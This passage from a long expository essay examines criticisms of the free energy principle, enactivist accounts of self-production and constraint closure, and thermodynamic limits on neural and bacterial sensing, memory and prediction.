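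The match is exact because Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants to produce it, as they make plain. Under their first assumption, the agent no longer learns from its observations. It always believes that the arms are at ψ₀ and acts to make this true. Under the second, fitting a heavier flywheel means that the agent trusts its senses less, although nothing in an engine corresponds to doubt. They also remark that the engine could be treated as the agent instead, a swap of roles like that of the stone and the air.

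Baltieri and colleagues consider it a "category mistake" to look for the generative model inside the governor, like saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. They think the model belongs to the scientist who uses it, and that the ease of the derivation suggests theories of this type may have limited power to explain cognition. They still value active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, psychology and physics.

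The engineers' account also answers a practical question that the derived equation leaves open. In the nineteenth century, governors sometimes made engines surge and slow instead of running steadily. The full equations include friction in the arms, and they show that the speed settles only if

b/m > 2G/(Iω₀)

where b is the friction constant, m is the mass of a ball and ω₀ is the steady speed. If a mechanic oils the joints too well, the oscillations grow. At the same speed, twice the load requires twice the friction. The equation that Baltieri and colleagues recover from inference contains no friction, and they rely on the standard analysis for the conditions of stability.

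Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, defends such descriptions by noting that astronomers can treat the Moon as a sphere without any error at the scale of its orbit, although anyone landing there needs to know where the craters are. On this view, neural activity can be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale. The coarse description is enough for astronomers because craters make no difference to the orbit. The dispute is over whether the details that the free energy principle omits make a difference to thinking, and the principle cannot settle it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues draw a related distinction between scientists who draw inferences with a model and a system that draws inferences within one. They hold that successful mathematics is not enough to establish the second, which also requires philosophical premises.

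### An organism with nothing to learn

Some writers use the free energy principle to explain specific abilities, claiming for example that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. Byrnes tests such claims with an imagined organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It repairs itself and keeps its chemistry within limits, but it gains nothing by learning about surroundings that never vary, so natural selection gives it no machinery for doing so. Byrnes grants that such a creature is unlikely to exist, but it is possible, and the principle would apply to it as to any other organism.

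A principle that is true of organisms whether or not they learn cannot imply that they learn. Byrnes compares the claim that it does to "As a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics, stars burn hydrogen". Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of deriving motion from energy, applies to everything else as well as stars, so the burning must follow from something more specific, such as the temperature and pressure in a star's core.

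Critics can use the thought experiment to test any claim that the principle implies a certain ability, by looking for a simple persisting system that lacks it. A charitable reader might take the claim about learning to mean only that learning often helps an organism survive, but Byrnes notes that biologists already knew that.

Defenders could keep the original claim by using "learn" in a weaker sense. In the discussion below the post, one of them held that even a rock "learns" about its surroundings, in the sense that the stone in the weather encoded the air temperature. But if a stone's warming up counts as learning, the claim that animals learn no longer implies that they have memories or that experience will change what they do.

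### Universal laws that physicists cannot do without

The most obvious reply to Byrnes also uses Hamiltonian mechanics. One commenter applied the post's arguments to that theory. By their reasoning, Hamiltonian mechanics must be a bad starting point for understanding atoms because it also applies to stars. This conclusion is absurd, so being universal does not make a theory useless.

Byrnes had anticipated this with another example, Noether's theorem, which links every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. A molecule alone in empty space keeps its angular momentum because space is the same in every direction. A physicist could prove this without mentioning the theorem, but would repeat most of the steps in the theorem's own proof. Hamiltonian mechanics is also hard to avoid, because a physicist who refused to learn it would keep running into it when working on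 practical problems. Other mathematical truths never come up unless somebody looks for them. Byrnes puts the free energy principle in this group because he has found no specific claim about the brain's algorithms that is harder to express without it.

Noether's theorem also shows how a universal statement can help explain a difference. An electric field picks out one direction in space, so a molecule with unequal charge at its two ends can gain or lose angular momentum when the field is on. The theorem applies with or without the field, and the field accounts for the difference. Similarly, the free energy principle might help explain why one animal plans and another does not, once a scientist adds a generative model for each.

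The main question is whether the principle adds anything to the explanation in that combination. An engineer loses nothing by leaving it out of an account of the thermostat or the governor. But Leventov thinks that without it, it would be hard to make sense of an experiment in which cultured neurons appeared to learn the video game Pong. Whether that is right depends on the experiment, not on how general the principle is.

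Another general approach in neuroscience starts from the assumption that neurons encode signals as well as physics allows. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) discusses attempts to derive the neural code from this assumption. In favourable cases the derivation leaves no adjustable numbers, so a measurement can contradict it. The lecture describes this as a serious programme "precisely because it has the possibility of failure". The governor's modellers, by contrast, were free to choose α, the precisions and the effect of action, and could have matched many other devices.

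Another defence treats the principle as a definition. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that it aims to say precisely how matter can have beliefs, and that only by trying can we learn whether the ordinary idea of a belief is coherent. Ordinary ideas can turn out not to be, as when Bertrand Russell showed that assuming every property defines a set leads to a contradiction. Byrnes replied that a definition of "agent" that included people and excluded rocks and flames would be interesting, particularly if nobody could restate it without the free energy principle. Friston's typology of particles does not yet provide such a definition, since a thermostat appears to meet its coupling condition for the most advanced kind of particle.

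### The comparison with natural selection

In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy takes up a more specific objection, which he calls the triviality worry. If a rabbit bolts when it hears a rustle, a theorist can say that it had a strong prior belief that a fox was nearby, and if it stays, that the belief was weak. Because the rabbit counts as minimising its free energy either way, the theorist has not explained what it did.

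Hohwy answers that people can tell such stories about natural selection too. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran wrote a spoof evolutionary explanation of why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some readers took it seriously. Such stories don't discredit evolution, because detailed evidence supports it elsewhere. Hohwy concludes that researchers should posit a prior belief only when they have independent evidence for it. Experiments suggest, for instance, that people expect light to come from above, objects to move slowly and other people to be looking at them. Once experimenters have measured such an expectation in one task, they can use it to explain behaviour in another without adjusting it to fit.

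This answers the triviality worry well. It shows how a free-energy explanation of a particular illusion or action can avoid being a just-so story, and it makes the theory's standing depend on the evidence for such explanations. Hohwy concedes that this evidence falls far short of the evidence biologists have for evolution.

However, the comparison with natural selection is weaker as a reply to the generality argument, because natural selection does not apply to everything that persists. It requires things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so it does not apply to stones. It also explains differences between related organisms. Many cave fish are blind while their relatives in surface streams can see, because eyes take a lot of energy to maintain and are useless in the dark. According to Colombo and Wright, Friston and colleagues have compared the principle to a "tautology in natural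 selection", that organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. But biologists' explanations rely on variation, inheritance and local conditions, and very little on that tautology.

Hohwy also argues that the principle must be true everywhere or nowhere, because such a fundamental explanation displaces its rivals. If the lights go out at home, a possum may have brought down the power line, but that becomes less likely once we learn that the whole neighbourhood is dark. This reasoning works when two hypotheses offer different causes for the same event, but a redescription offers no cause. Saying that the house is "in a state of zero current" does not make the possum any less likely, and saying that a rabbit minimises free energy is not evidence against any account of how its brain works.

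Hohwy names some findings that would refute the principle. One is evidence that signals descending through the brain's hierarchy do not carry estimates of precision. That finding would count against a theory of the cortex, but it would not affect the principle's description of a rock. Another is a creature that stays within a limited range of states without acting to do so. Hohwy notes that a rock would qualify, and suggests limiting the principle to things that keep moving among their usual states. Rocks have since been accepted as instances of the principle.

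### From the principle to a model of an animal

Leventov's main defence is to separate the free energy principle from active inference, which Leventov considers a process theory, meaning a description of the steps by which a system works. The principle covers only beliefs about the present, whereas active inference adds that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. Those additions could be false of a given animal, so active inference is not empty. Kearney also calls it falsifiable and notes recent attempts to distinguish it from rival theories of cognition.

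But Leventov also finds the usual derivation of active inference from the principle unconvincing, and regards the theory as "merely inspired by" it. On this view, active inference avoids the charge of emptiness but loses the support that the principle was supposed to give it, because the fact that every organism conforms to the principle is no evidence that any brain works by active inference.

In *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, the philosopher Daniel Williams separates two readings of the free energy principle. On the descriptive reading, anyone can redescribe a self-organising system as minimising free energy. This is plausibly true of all such systems and has no important consequences for how brains work. On the explanatory reading, systems keep themselves in existence by minimising free energy. This would matter for neuroscience, but a system could exist without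 doing it. Williams points out that it is invalid to defend the principle on the first reading and then draw conclusions about the brain from the second.

The generality argument therefore succeeds against the principle alone, but not against the principle combined with a specific model. The argument's first premise is then false, because a model of how a rabbit weighs the possibility of a fox against that of wind doesn't apply to every persisting system, and may not apply even to rabbits. Byrnes agrees, and doesn't object to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus together interpret the senses by approximate Bayesian inference, even if the calculations include a term called variational free energy.

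A critic can still ask which part of the combination provides the explanation. Colombo and Wright consider predictive coding, the proposal that higher levels of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send back the errors. They doubt that the evidence favours it over other algorithms. They also point out that bacteria and bladder cells have no such hierarchy, so not everything covered by the principle can minimise free energy through predictive coding. And if brains do turn out to work this way, a biologist looking for the mechanism can credit predictive coding rather than the principle. Colombo and Wright do not reject the principle for this reason. They think the searches for general principles and for mechanisms serve different aims and should both continue.

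*The Problems with Prediction* describes a trade-off for predictive processing. If theorists apply it broadly, they have to say how organisms without neurons carry it out. If they restrict it to brains, it loses some of its promise as a unifying theory.

Disputes over specific models differ from the dispute over stones. Byrnes imagines a lizard that seeks warmth when cold and shade when hot. If its brain uses reinforcement learning, with a comfortable temperature as the reward, Byrnes argues that describing the lizard as "predicting" a constant temperature adds only confusion. Leventov rightly replies that, for a real lizard, scientists have to find out which algorithm predicts its behaviour better. Leventov would start with active inference because it includes a form of reinforcement learning as a special case, when the senses are free of noise. But evidence for the wider theory would have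 to come from a lizard that departs from this special case, perhaps by leaving a comfortable spot to inspect an unfamiliar one in the way that expected free energy predicts.

Byrnes and Leventov also disagree about whether perception and action can share one algorithm. When someone expects a falling ball to bounce and it does not, they see what happened instead, and the brain can adjust its prediction to match. But when a throw misses, nothing shows which other throw would have hit the target. Byrnes concludes that the brain needs at least partly separate methods for perception and action, and that using a single equation for both obscures this. Leventov answers that the two always work together in one brain, and that a theory of the combined system is useful too. The objection about generality does not apply to this dispute, because recordings from the relevant parts of the brain could support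 either side.

Some defenders have used specific models to draw the contrast that critics demand. Byrnes distinguishes a thermostat from a supercomputer that forecasts the weather, because the supercomputer produces a signal now that approximates a later one. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, propose a similar boundary within active inference. Many organisms regulate themselves in response to present conditions, but on their account cognition begins when an organism's generative model lets it consider situations that are not occurring. A biologist could test whether a lizard meets this condition by blocking its usual path to a warm rock that it cannot see and watching whether it takes a route it has never used.

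## Self-production as the mark of minds

A lizard that cannot find warmth eventually dies, but when a thermostat's heater breaks, only the people in the room are worse off. Supporters of the enactive approach, a school of thought in philosophy and cognitive science, base their account of mind on this difference. They accept that a mind needs a constant supply of free energy, but they think what matters is that an organism uses this energy to make and maintain itself, and can fail to do so.

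### Making oneself and making sense

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed the idea of autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. These components must keep regenerating the network and set it apart as a distinct thing in space. In a cell, enzymes help make other enzymes and the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away.

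A crystal is ordered and may last for centuries, but it is not autopoietic, because it does not keep producing its own parts. A cell constantly replaces its molecules, but the way they produce one another persists. Friston and several co-authors have nonetheless called a system autopoietic if its own activity keeps the probabilities of its states constant. Enactivists object that this confuses persistence with self-production.

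Maturana and Varela regarded living as a form of cognition. The philosopher Evan Thompson developed this into a theory of the continuity of life and mind in *Mind in Life* (2007). The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff (2018) describes the strongest form of the continuity thesis as the claim that life foreshadows mind and that the two have the same basic organisation. The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food for the bacterium only because it can digest it. Enactivists call this "sense-making".

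Autopoiesis alone cannot explain why anything is better or worse for a cell. A cell either produces itself or does not, so a starving bacterium is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate its states and its interactions with its surroundings to turn away from courses that would kill it. An adaptive bacterium can make a mistake, such as swimming towards a harmful chemical, and survive by turning back.

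### How a cell channels its own work

In Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, a 2026 podcast interview, the philosopher Kathryn Nave criticizes two ways of understanding self-production. One ties it to chemical synthesis and membranes, which makes it hard to apply to a whole animal. The other extends it to any process whose output affects its input, which includes a simple oscillator. Nave prefers a more exact idea, "constraint closure", which Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil developed.

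A constraint is a structure that limits how a process can unfold, making it do something it otherwise would not. Hot gas in the open spreads in every direction, but inside a cylinder it can only push the piston. The gas supplies the energy, and the cylinder directs it without changing during the stroke.

In a bacterium such as *E. coli*, the constraints depend on one another. Enzymes in the membrane use energy from food to pump protons out of the cell. The membrane stops the protons from leaking back, so a difference in charge and concentration builds up, equivalent to about 170 millivolts. Protons re-enter mainly through another enzyme, ATP synthase, and each releases about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules on the way. Three or four protons supply enough energy to make one ATP molecule. ATP powers the assembly of proteins, including the pumps and ATP synthase, and other enzymes use it to make the fatty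 molecules of the membrane.

If the membrane tears, the protons mix and their energy turns into heat. If the gradient collapses, the cell has less ATP to make the enzymes that repair the membrane. ATP synthase takes roughly a hundredth of a second to make an ATP molecule and lasts for hours or longer, so it counts as a fixed structure while it works. But it eventually wears out, and the cell can replace it only by using the other constraints. *What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) defines the closure of constraints as this kind of circle, in which each constraint channels a process that maintains another.

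Nave contrasts the cell with a robot that moves towards sunlight to charge the solar panels that power its movement. The robot's processes form a loop, but its structure does not depend on them. In a dark cupboard, the robot stops but stays intact and starts again when the light returns, whereas a cell without energy falls apart.

Bacterial spores complicate this contrast. Like the robot, they can stop and restart: they can survive for decades with little or no detectable metabolism and revive when nutrients return. A defender of constraint closure can reply that the spore's structure came from a cell's own activity, whereas the robot's came from a factory. This is reasonable, but it moves the emphasis from whether a thing can stop and restart to where its parts came from.

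Nave also applies the contrast to artificial intelligence. Engineers can build a machine one part at a time, whereas a cell's processes have to run together from the start. Nave concludes that this difference clearly separates organisms from current AI systems. The difference is real, but someone who thinks a machine could have a mind will ask why something must build itself to think.

### Organisms that keep changing

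Di Paolo and other enactivists object to the steady state that Friston's earlier derivation assumes. They argue that organisms are historical, meaning that what happens to an organism changes what can happen to it next. Someone who learns to drive, for example, acquires responses to mirrors and pedals that were not possible for them before. The enactivists also argue that adaptivity breaks the steady state, because an organism can turn away from a fatal course only by changing the rules that its states follow.

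The argument from adaptivity would also apply to a room with a thermostat. A person who starts to shiver changes the rules for their body temperature, but a model that includes the shivering can still have fixed rules and constant probabilities, as can a model of the room that includes the thermostat.

Learning to drive is a harder case for the principle because people don't regularly return to the state they were in before they learned. A defender could treat a lifetime as one large steady state in which a person moves among smaller ones, such as waking and sleeping, but this requires the person to keep returning to each smaller one. Defenders can also say that steady states are approximations that hold for a while. Enactivists answer that biologists then need a separate theory of when the approximation holds and what happens between steady states, because they can't derive this from the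 assumption that it holds.

Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) extends the criticism. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, Nave attacks the claim that a living system must consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* places the free energy principle in the tradition of cybernetics, which explains both guided missiles and animals by feedback that restores stability. Nave objects that organisms are inherently unstable and exist only by continually producing themselves.

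Nave was at first drawn to the free-energy principle's account of error. If certain features define a person, that person can be wrong about how to preserve them, for example by thinking that a body temperature of 43 °C is harmless. The standard for error differs between species and individuals, though it is not a matter of opinion. Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), describes how the principle treats an organism's existence as the stability of a set of essential variables. But an organism can change a great deal without ceasing to exist. Nave recalls a passage in the free-energy literature that equates such a change with the organism's death, and calls this clearly false.

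A person's needs can reverse during development. Before birth, most of the blood leaving the right side of the heart bypasses the lungs through a vessel called the ductus arteriosus, and the foetus depends on the vessel staying open. It should close within days of birth, and if it stays wide open it can cause heart failure. A modeller could build this reversal into a description of the human life cycle, because nearly everyone goes through it. The flatworms that grew barium-tolerant heads in Levin's laboratory are a stronger case for Nave, because they had no usual way of living with barium.

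On Nave's account, an organism that changes in this way survives because its parts keep maintaining one another, even if they are no longer the same parts. Colombo (2025) reviewed Nave's *A Drive to Survive* for the *BJPS Review of Books*. Colombo and Wright had earlier pointed to the same tension between the free energy principle and the historical character of living things.

One version of Friston's argument applies to whole paths through time and needs no steady state. It meets part of the objection, but it still starts from a fixed list of quantities. Chollat-Namy and Montévil argue that biologists could not write such a list in advance, because organisms produce new functions, which bring new quantities to measure. No list for the ancestors of birds would have included wing area. A physicist could answer that the positions and speeds of atoms would be enough to describe any organism.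 That may be true in principle, but a list of atoms would not help explain why an animal went to look for food.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil use psychedelic drugs as a test case. Large doses make brain activity more varied, which seems to conflict with the principle that organisms keep the entropy of their states low. Friston and the neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris reply that the drugs temporarily loosen the brain's most general beliefs, which lets it settle on better ones, so free energy falls in the long run. Chollat-Namy and Montévil think instead that temporary disorder lets the brain reorganise in ways that were not possible before. Both accounts predict a disordered phase followed by lasting change, so a patient's recovery does not favour either.

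### Adding autonomy to the free energy principle

Some philosophers would rather supplement the free energy principle than replace it. In *Between pebbles and organisms* (2021), van Es and Kirchhoff accept that a pebble has a Markov blanket, with both active and sensory states, and then look for something in the theory that would distinguish the pebble from an organism.

Active states do not pick out living things, since a pebble has them too. How widely a thing's internal states vary may not either. This variation is low for a pebble and high for a bacterium, but a large enough beach of pebbles, each warming and shifting differently, might match the bacterium. Being out of equilibrium also fails to pick out living things, because some lifeless systems stay in nonequilibrium steady states.

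They therefore borrow the enactive idea of autonomy, which has two parts. A system is operationally closed if each of its processes enables, and depends on, at least one other process in the system. It is precarious if those processes would run down without one another. In a cell, metabolism supplies the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange sustains both metabolism and the membrane. For a pebble, they list flowing water, other hard stones, the pebble's movement and the wear on its surface. The water moves the pebble, and the water, stones and movement all contribute to the wear, but the wear enables none of them, so there is no loop.

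Mutual dependence between processes distinguishes a cell from a pebble, but a candle flame also has it, because the flame burns wax vapour that its own heat produces. Constraint closure excludes the flame, because the flame uses up the wick and the wax without making either.

| System | Do its processes form a loop? | Do its structures rebuild one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Pebble in a river | No | No |
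| Sun-seeking robot | Yes | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Living cell | Yes | Yes |

Van Es and Kirchhoff try to translate autonomy back into free-energy terms by giving each process its own Markov blanket and putting another around the whole network. But this also describes a beach, which has a blanket and is made of things that have blankets. They also consider describing the links between processes as coupling. But coupled systems must influence each other, whereas one process can enable another without getting anything back directly. Coupled systems can also hinder each other.

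Precariousness causes a further problem. In Van Es and Kirchhoff's translation of autonomy into the terms of the free energy principle, when one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive highly surprising input and tend to stop too, so the failure can spread through the network. Real cells often have a second way to do the same job, so one failure need not spread. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can reproduce only "a limited version of autonomy".

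The distinction between pebbles and organisms comes almost entirely from the added idea of self-production. A biologist can trace which processes enable which without calculating a free energy, and so can tell a cell from a pebble before translating self-production into Markov blankets. Van Es and Kirchhoff present this translation as a proof of concept and call for simulations. A simulation could give the free energy principle a real role if, for instance, it predicted which process a damaged cell would restore first and a map of the links between processes did not.

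Some enactivists also doubt that a blanket can stand in for a cell's boundary, because the cell makes its membrane whereas a theorist posits the blanket. Some outside influences bypass the membrane, as when ionising radiation passes through it and damages DNA directly. A modeller could reply that the damaged DNA counts as a sensory state, because a blanket need not be a physical surface. The enactivists grant that the disagreement depends partly on how each side defines "inside" and "outside".

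### Bacteria and brains

Enactivists face a version of the objection raised against the free energy principle. Bacteria, mushrooms, oak trees and kidney cells all make and maintain themselves, so self-production cannot explain why some organisms plan and others do not. It cannot explain changes within one organism either. A person under deep general anaesthesia keeps making enzymes and repairing membranes, so an anaesthetic must remove consciousness by changing something else.

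One reply is to accept that bacteria have very simple minds. This fits the continuity thesis that mind begins with life and becomes more elaborate. But it makes self-production a mark of life, and what nervous systems contribute remains a separate question.

Asked why organisms need brains at all, Nave told Brain Inspired, "I don't have a great answer yet", and offered a sketch. A slime mould can divide and pass an obstacle on both sides, but a person has to choose one side, so all the person's parts must act together. Nave suggests that a brain helps to hold such a body together because it can produce the same result through many different internal arrangements, so other parts can compensate when one fails. The sketch is incomplete, because an oak tree also has to remain a single organism and does so without a nervous system. The missing condition may be fast movement, since an oak never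 has to choose a direction quickly.

Nave does not expect to derive every feature of mind from metabolism. On this account, detached thought about the world comes late and has a social origin. People's ways of surviving both depend on one another and conflict, and by negotiating with others, people form the idea of a reality beyond their own needs. Octopuses are a difficulty for this view. They live mostly alone, yet some carry coconut shells to hide in later, which suggests at least some planning without much negotiation.

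Self-production might still guide research on brains by helping scientists tell function from noise. Neuroscientists often average over repeated trials to remove variation. Nave proposes asking whether the organism depends on that variation to keep itself going. Small differences between repetitions of a movement, for instance, can protect the joints from damage. The connections between neurons also change constantly while behaviour stays the same, and Nave thinks some of this change may prepare the brain for new situations. Nave compares it to hidden genetic differences among surface fish, which affect their eyes only when the fish grow up in cave water. The evidence from the fish does not show that the same is true of brains, and Nave accepts that nobody could tell in advance which variations will prove useful.

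Other enactivists look for self-maintenance in behaviour itself. Practising a movement makes it easier to repeat, and without practice the skill fades. A nervous system can therefore support habits that maintain themselves in a way that resembles metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, separate the goals of perception and movement from those of the organism as a whole. This helps to explain smoking, a habit that sustains itself while damaging the body it depends on, which would be hard to explain if every goal were traced to survival.

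This reply makes a specific claim about nervous systems, but it needs a further condition because the river to which Moralez and Favela compared learning also maintains its own channel, which silts up if the water stops. To distinguish habits from rivers, enactivists can require several habits that maintain one another, as constraint closure requires several constraints. A smoker's morning coffee may prompt a cigarette, and the cigarette break may prompt another coffee. Researchers could test for such a network by interrupting one habit and measuring whether the others weaken.

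## Thermodynamic limits on sensing, memory and thought

Sensing, remembering and planning all take energy, whatever makes something a mind. Some scientists therefore make a smaller claim than Annila, Friston or the enactivists, without defining minds in physical terms. They calculate the least energy that a task such as remembering could take, measure how much organisms use for it, and ask whether the need for energy has shaped how organisms work.

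### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where kT is again Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. A box with a single gas molecule in it shows why. Let the molecule's position stand for a bit, 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, an experimenter has to get the molecule into the left half wherever it started, for instance by pushing in a piston from the right. The molecule keeps striking the piston, so the push takes work. Halving the volume slowly at a constant temperature takes exactly kT ln 2, which the box passes to its surroundings as heat. A faster push takes more.

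Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so splitting one ATP molecule releases enough energy for about 27 erasures. A brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The physicist Jared Kaplan told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that this kind of figure is a reasonable but loose upper bound, and that the brain almost certainly computes far less. The physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that Landauer's formula covers only a simple case, and real devices dissipate more. In principle, a computer that never discarded information could avoid this minimum altogether.

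### How far neurons are above the minimum

Neurons use far more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum. Karbowski (2024), in *Information thermodynamics*, estimates that a chemical synapse, a junction where one neuron signals to another by releasing molecules, uses about 100,000 kT to pass on one bit, roughly 140,000 times the minimum. Storing a bit in a synapse during learning takes about 5 million kT, roughly 7 million times the minimum. The blowfly's visual system uses a similar amount for transmission, about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit according to *Brain activity and cognition*, or some 200,000 kT. At Karbowski's 100,000 kT per bit, a brain that used all its 20 watts for synaptic transmission could pass on about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second.

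Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) call the gap a "disturbing, contradictory observation", because other evidence suggests that the brain uses energy efficiently. Part of the explanation is that a neuron has to send its information from one place to another. *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling* (2022) derives a minimum energy per bit that depends on the distance, the sizes of the sender and receiver, and how soon the signal must arrive. Moving information has no fundamental minimum energy requirement, but moving it quickly can take a lot of energy in practice.

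*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use, but these combine to predict* estimates that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. Computer hardware has the same imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory about 64,000 times as much. Communication doesn't account for all of the cortex's inefficiency, because its computation alone is about a hundred million times less efficient than the ideal.

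The gap between the brain's energy use and its thermodynamic minimum depends on what counts as an erasure. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* treats each new stretch of a voltage signal as the erasure of the old one, and estimates that the brain uses only 1.26 times its minimum. On that count the minimum for a human brain is 2.37 watts, against the roughly 3 watts it uses for computing and communicating. But 2.37 watts corresponds to about 8 × 10²⁰ erased bits a second, or some nine billion for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A neuron that fires a few times a second passes on far less than that. Most of the erased detail would make no difference to any other neuron, so the estimate is weak evidence of how efficiently the brain handles the information it uses.

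Even a loose thermodynamic bound can rule out some ideas about how cells compute. *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells* (2021) considers a cell that tracks its own molecules as a conventional computer would, updating the whole list at every step. One step a second would take about 10¹⁰ times more power than a bacterium has, and up to 10¹⁵ times more than a larger cell has. If cells compute in the conventional way, they must ignore nearly all of their molecular detail.

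### Memory that does not help to predict

Landauer's bound concerns the loss of information. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found that keeping information can also waste energy. They consider a system at a constant temperature and an outside signal that does work on the system whenever it changes. Because the system responds to the signal, its state holds some memory of the signal's current value, and may also reveal something about the next value. Still and colleagues measure both with mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their result is

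W_diss / kT = I_mem − I_pred

W_diss is the average work irretrievably lost as the signal changes. I_mem is the information the system's state carries about the current signal, and I_pred is the information it carries about the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference, I_mem − I_pred, "useless nostalgia".

In a simple example, a tiny magnet can point up or down in a magnetic field. It has less energy when it lines up with the field, but thermal jostling makes it point the wrong way a tenth of the time. If the field is equally often up and down, the magnet's direction carries 0.368 nats of information about the field's direction. The field may reverse at each step, and the magnet then has time to settle again.

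| Chance that the field reverses | Magnet matches the next field | Memory (nats) | Predictive information (nats) | Lost work (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |

The magnet has the same memory in each row. All of that memory is useful and no work is lost when the field never changes, but none of it is useful when the field changes at random, like a coin toss.

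A direct calculation for the middle row gives the same answer. For the magnet to be wrong a tenth of the time, its two positions must differ in energy by kT ln 9, or 2.20 kT. A reversal of the field adds that much energy if the magnet was aligned and removes it if not, so the average work per step is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.20 = 0.176 kT. Of this, 0.146 kT is lost as the field changes and 0.03 kT as the magnet settles. Useless memory therefore sets a minimum for the total loss, as Still and colleagues prove in general. They also use the result to tighten Landauer's bound, showing that a device that erases a bit while holding useless memory must release at least kT ln 2 plus the energy lost to that memory.

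Still and colleagues conclude that any system that has a memory and approaches maximum efficiency must make predictions, at least implicitly. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) calls this a powerful argument for the emergence of predictive "agents", provided that surroundings push systems to be as efficient as possible. That condition is demanding, and efficiency alone would favour having no memory, since a system without one loses nothing to nostalgia. Still and colleagues point out that organisms need memory to function, and suggest that efficiency helps them compete. Both points come from biology rather than from the second law.

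The system that dissipates the least energy is also not always the best predictor. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) examines a sensor that follows a sine-wave signal. A sensor that tracked the signal perfectly would show its present level but not whether it was rising or falling. A slower sensor retains some information about the past, which removes this ambiguity, so it can predict better although it dissipates more. The same is true of signals that switch between two states at fairly regular intervals.

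Like the free energy principle, the equation covers lifeless things as well as neurons. It also leaves out much of what animals do. Still and colleagues assume that the system does not affect the signal, but an animal changes what it senses whenever it moves. And the equation covers only the work that the signal does on the system, while a sensory cell powers much of its activity with its own ATP.

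### What accurate sensing costs a bacterium

*E. coli* uses its own energy to track nutrient levels. When a nutrient binds to the bacterium's receptors, they become less active, and the bacterium swims straight for longer. Enzymes then attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors until they return to their usual activity. This return, called adaptation, lets the bacterium detect the next change whether the nutrient is scarce or plentiful. The number of tags acts as a memory of the recent concentration.

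If the tagging reactions obeyed detailed balance, the receptors would settle at a different level of activity for each concentration. The cell prevents this by driving the reactions round a cycle in one direction, using methyl groups from a high-energy molecule called SAM. The power it needs is approximately

power ∝ speed × ln(ε₀/ε)

Here ε is the error, the fraction by which the receptors miss their usual activity, and ε₀ is a constant that depends on the network. If ε₀ is 1, then at a given speed an error of 10 per cent takes 2.3 units of power, 1 per cent takes 4.6, and 0.1 per cent takes 6.9. Doubling the speed doubles the power. For a bacterium with an error of 1 per cent, adapting twice as fast would therefore take as much extra power as cutting the error a hundredfold.

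A model of the bacterium's network predicts that a cell short of energy will adapt more slowly but just as accurately. Experiments confirmed this in cells that gradually ran low on energy in a nutrient-poor medium. The prediction concerns one organism's sensory memory, and it could have failed, since the cells might instead have kept their speed and become less accurate.

Most of the energy used for sensing goes to staying ready to sense. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* estimates that a bacterium responding to one sudden change in concentration uses about a tenth of the energy it uses over the same period to keep its sensing apparatus running. The response gives it less than one bit of information. The human brain also uses a lot of energy just to keep running, and demanding tasks raise its energy use by only about 5 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's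 *How much energy does it take to think* (2025).

When a cell stores its receptor readings in chemically modified molecules, its precision depends on having enough receptors and time, enough molecules to hold the readings, and enough fuel. The scarcest of these limits precision, so extra fuel does not help a cell with too few receptors.

### Information that a system needs to survive

The energy requirements above do not depend on what the information is about. A bit about a harmless chemical can require as much energy as a bit about food. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to separate the information that matters to a system from mere correlation, which they call syntactic information. They define semantic information as the syntactic information that a system has about its environment and needs to keep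 existing.

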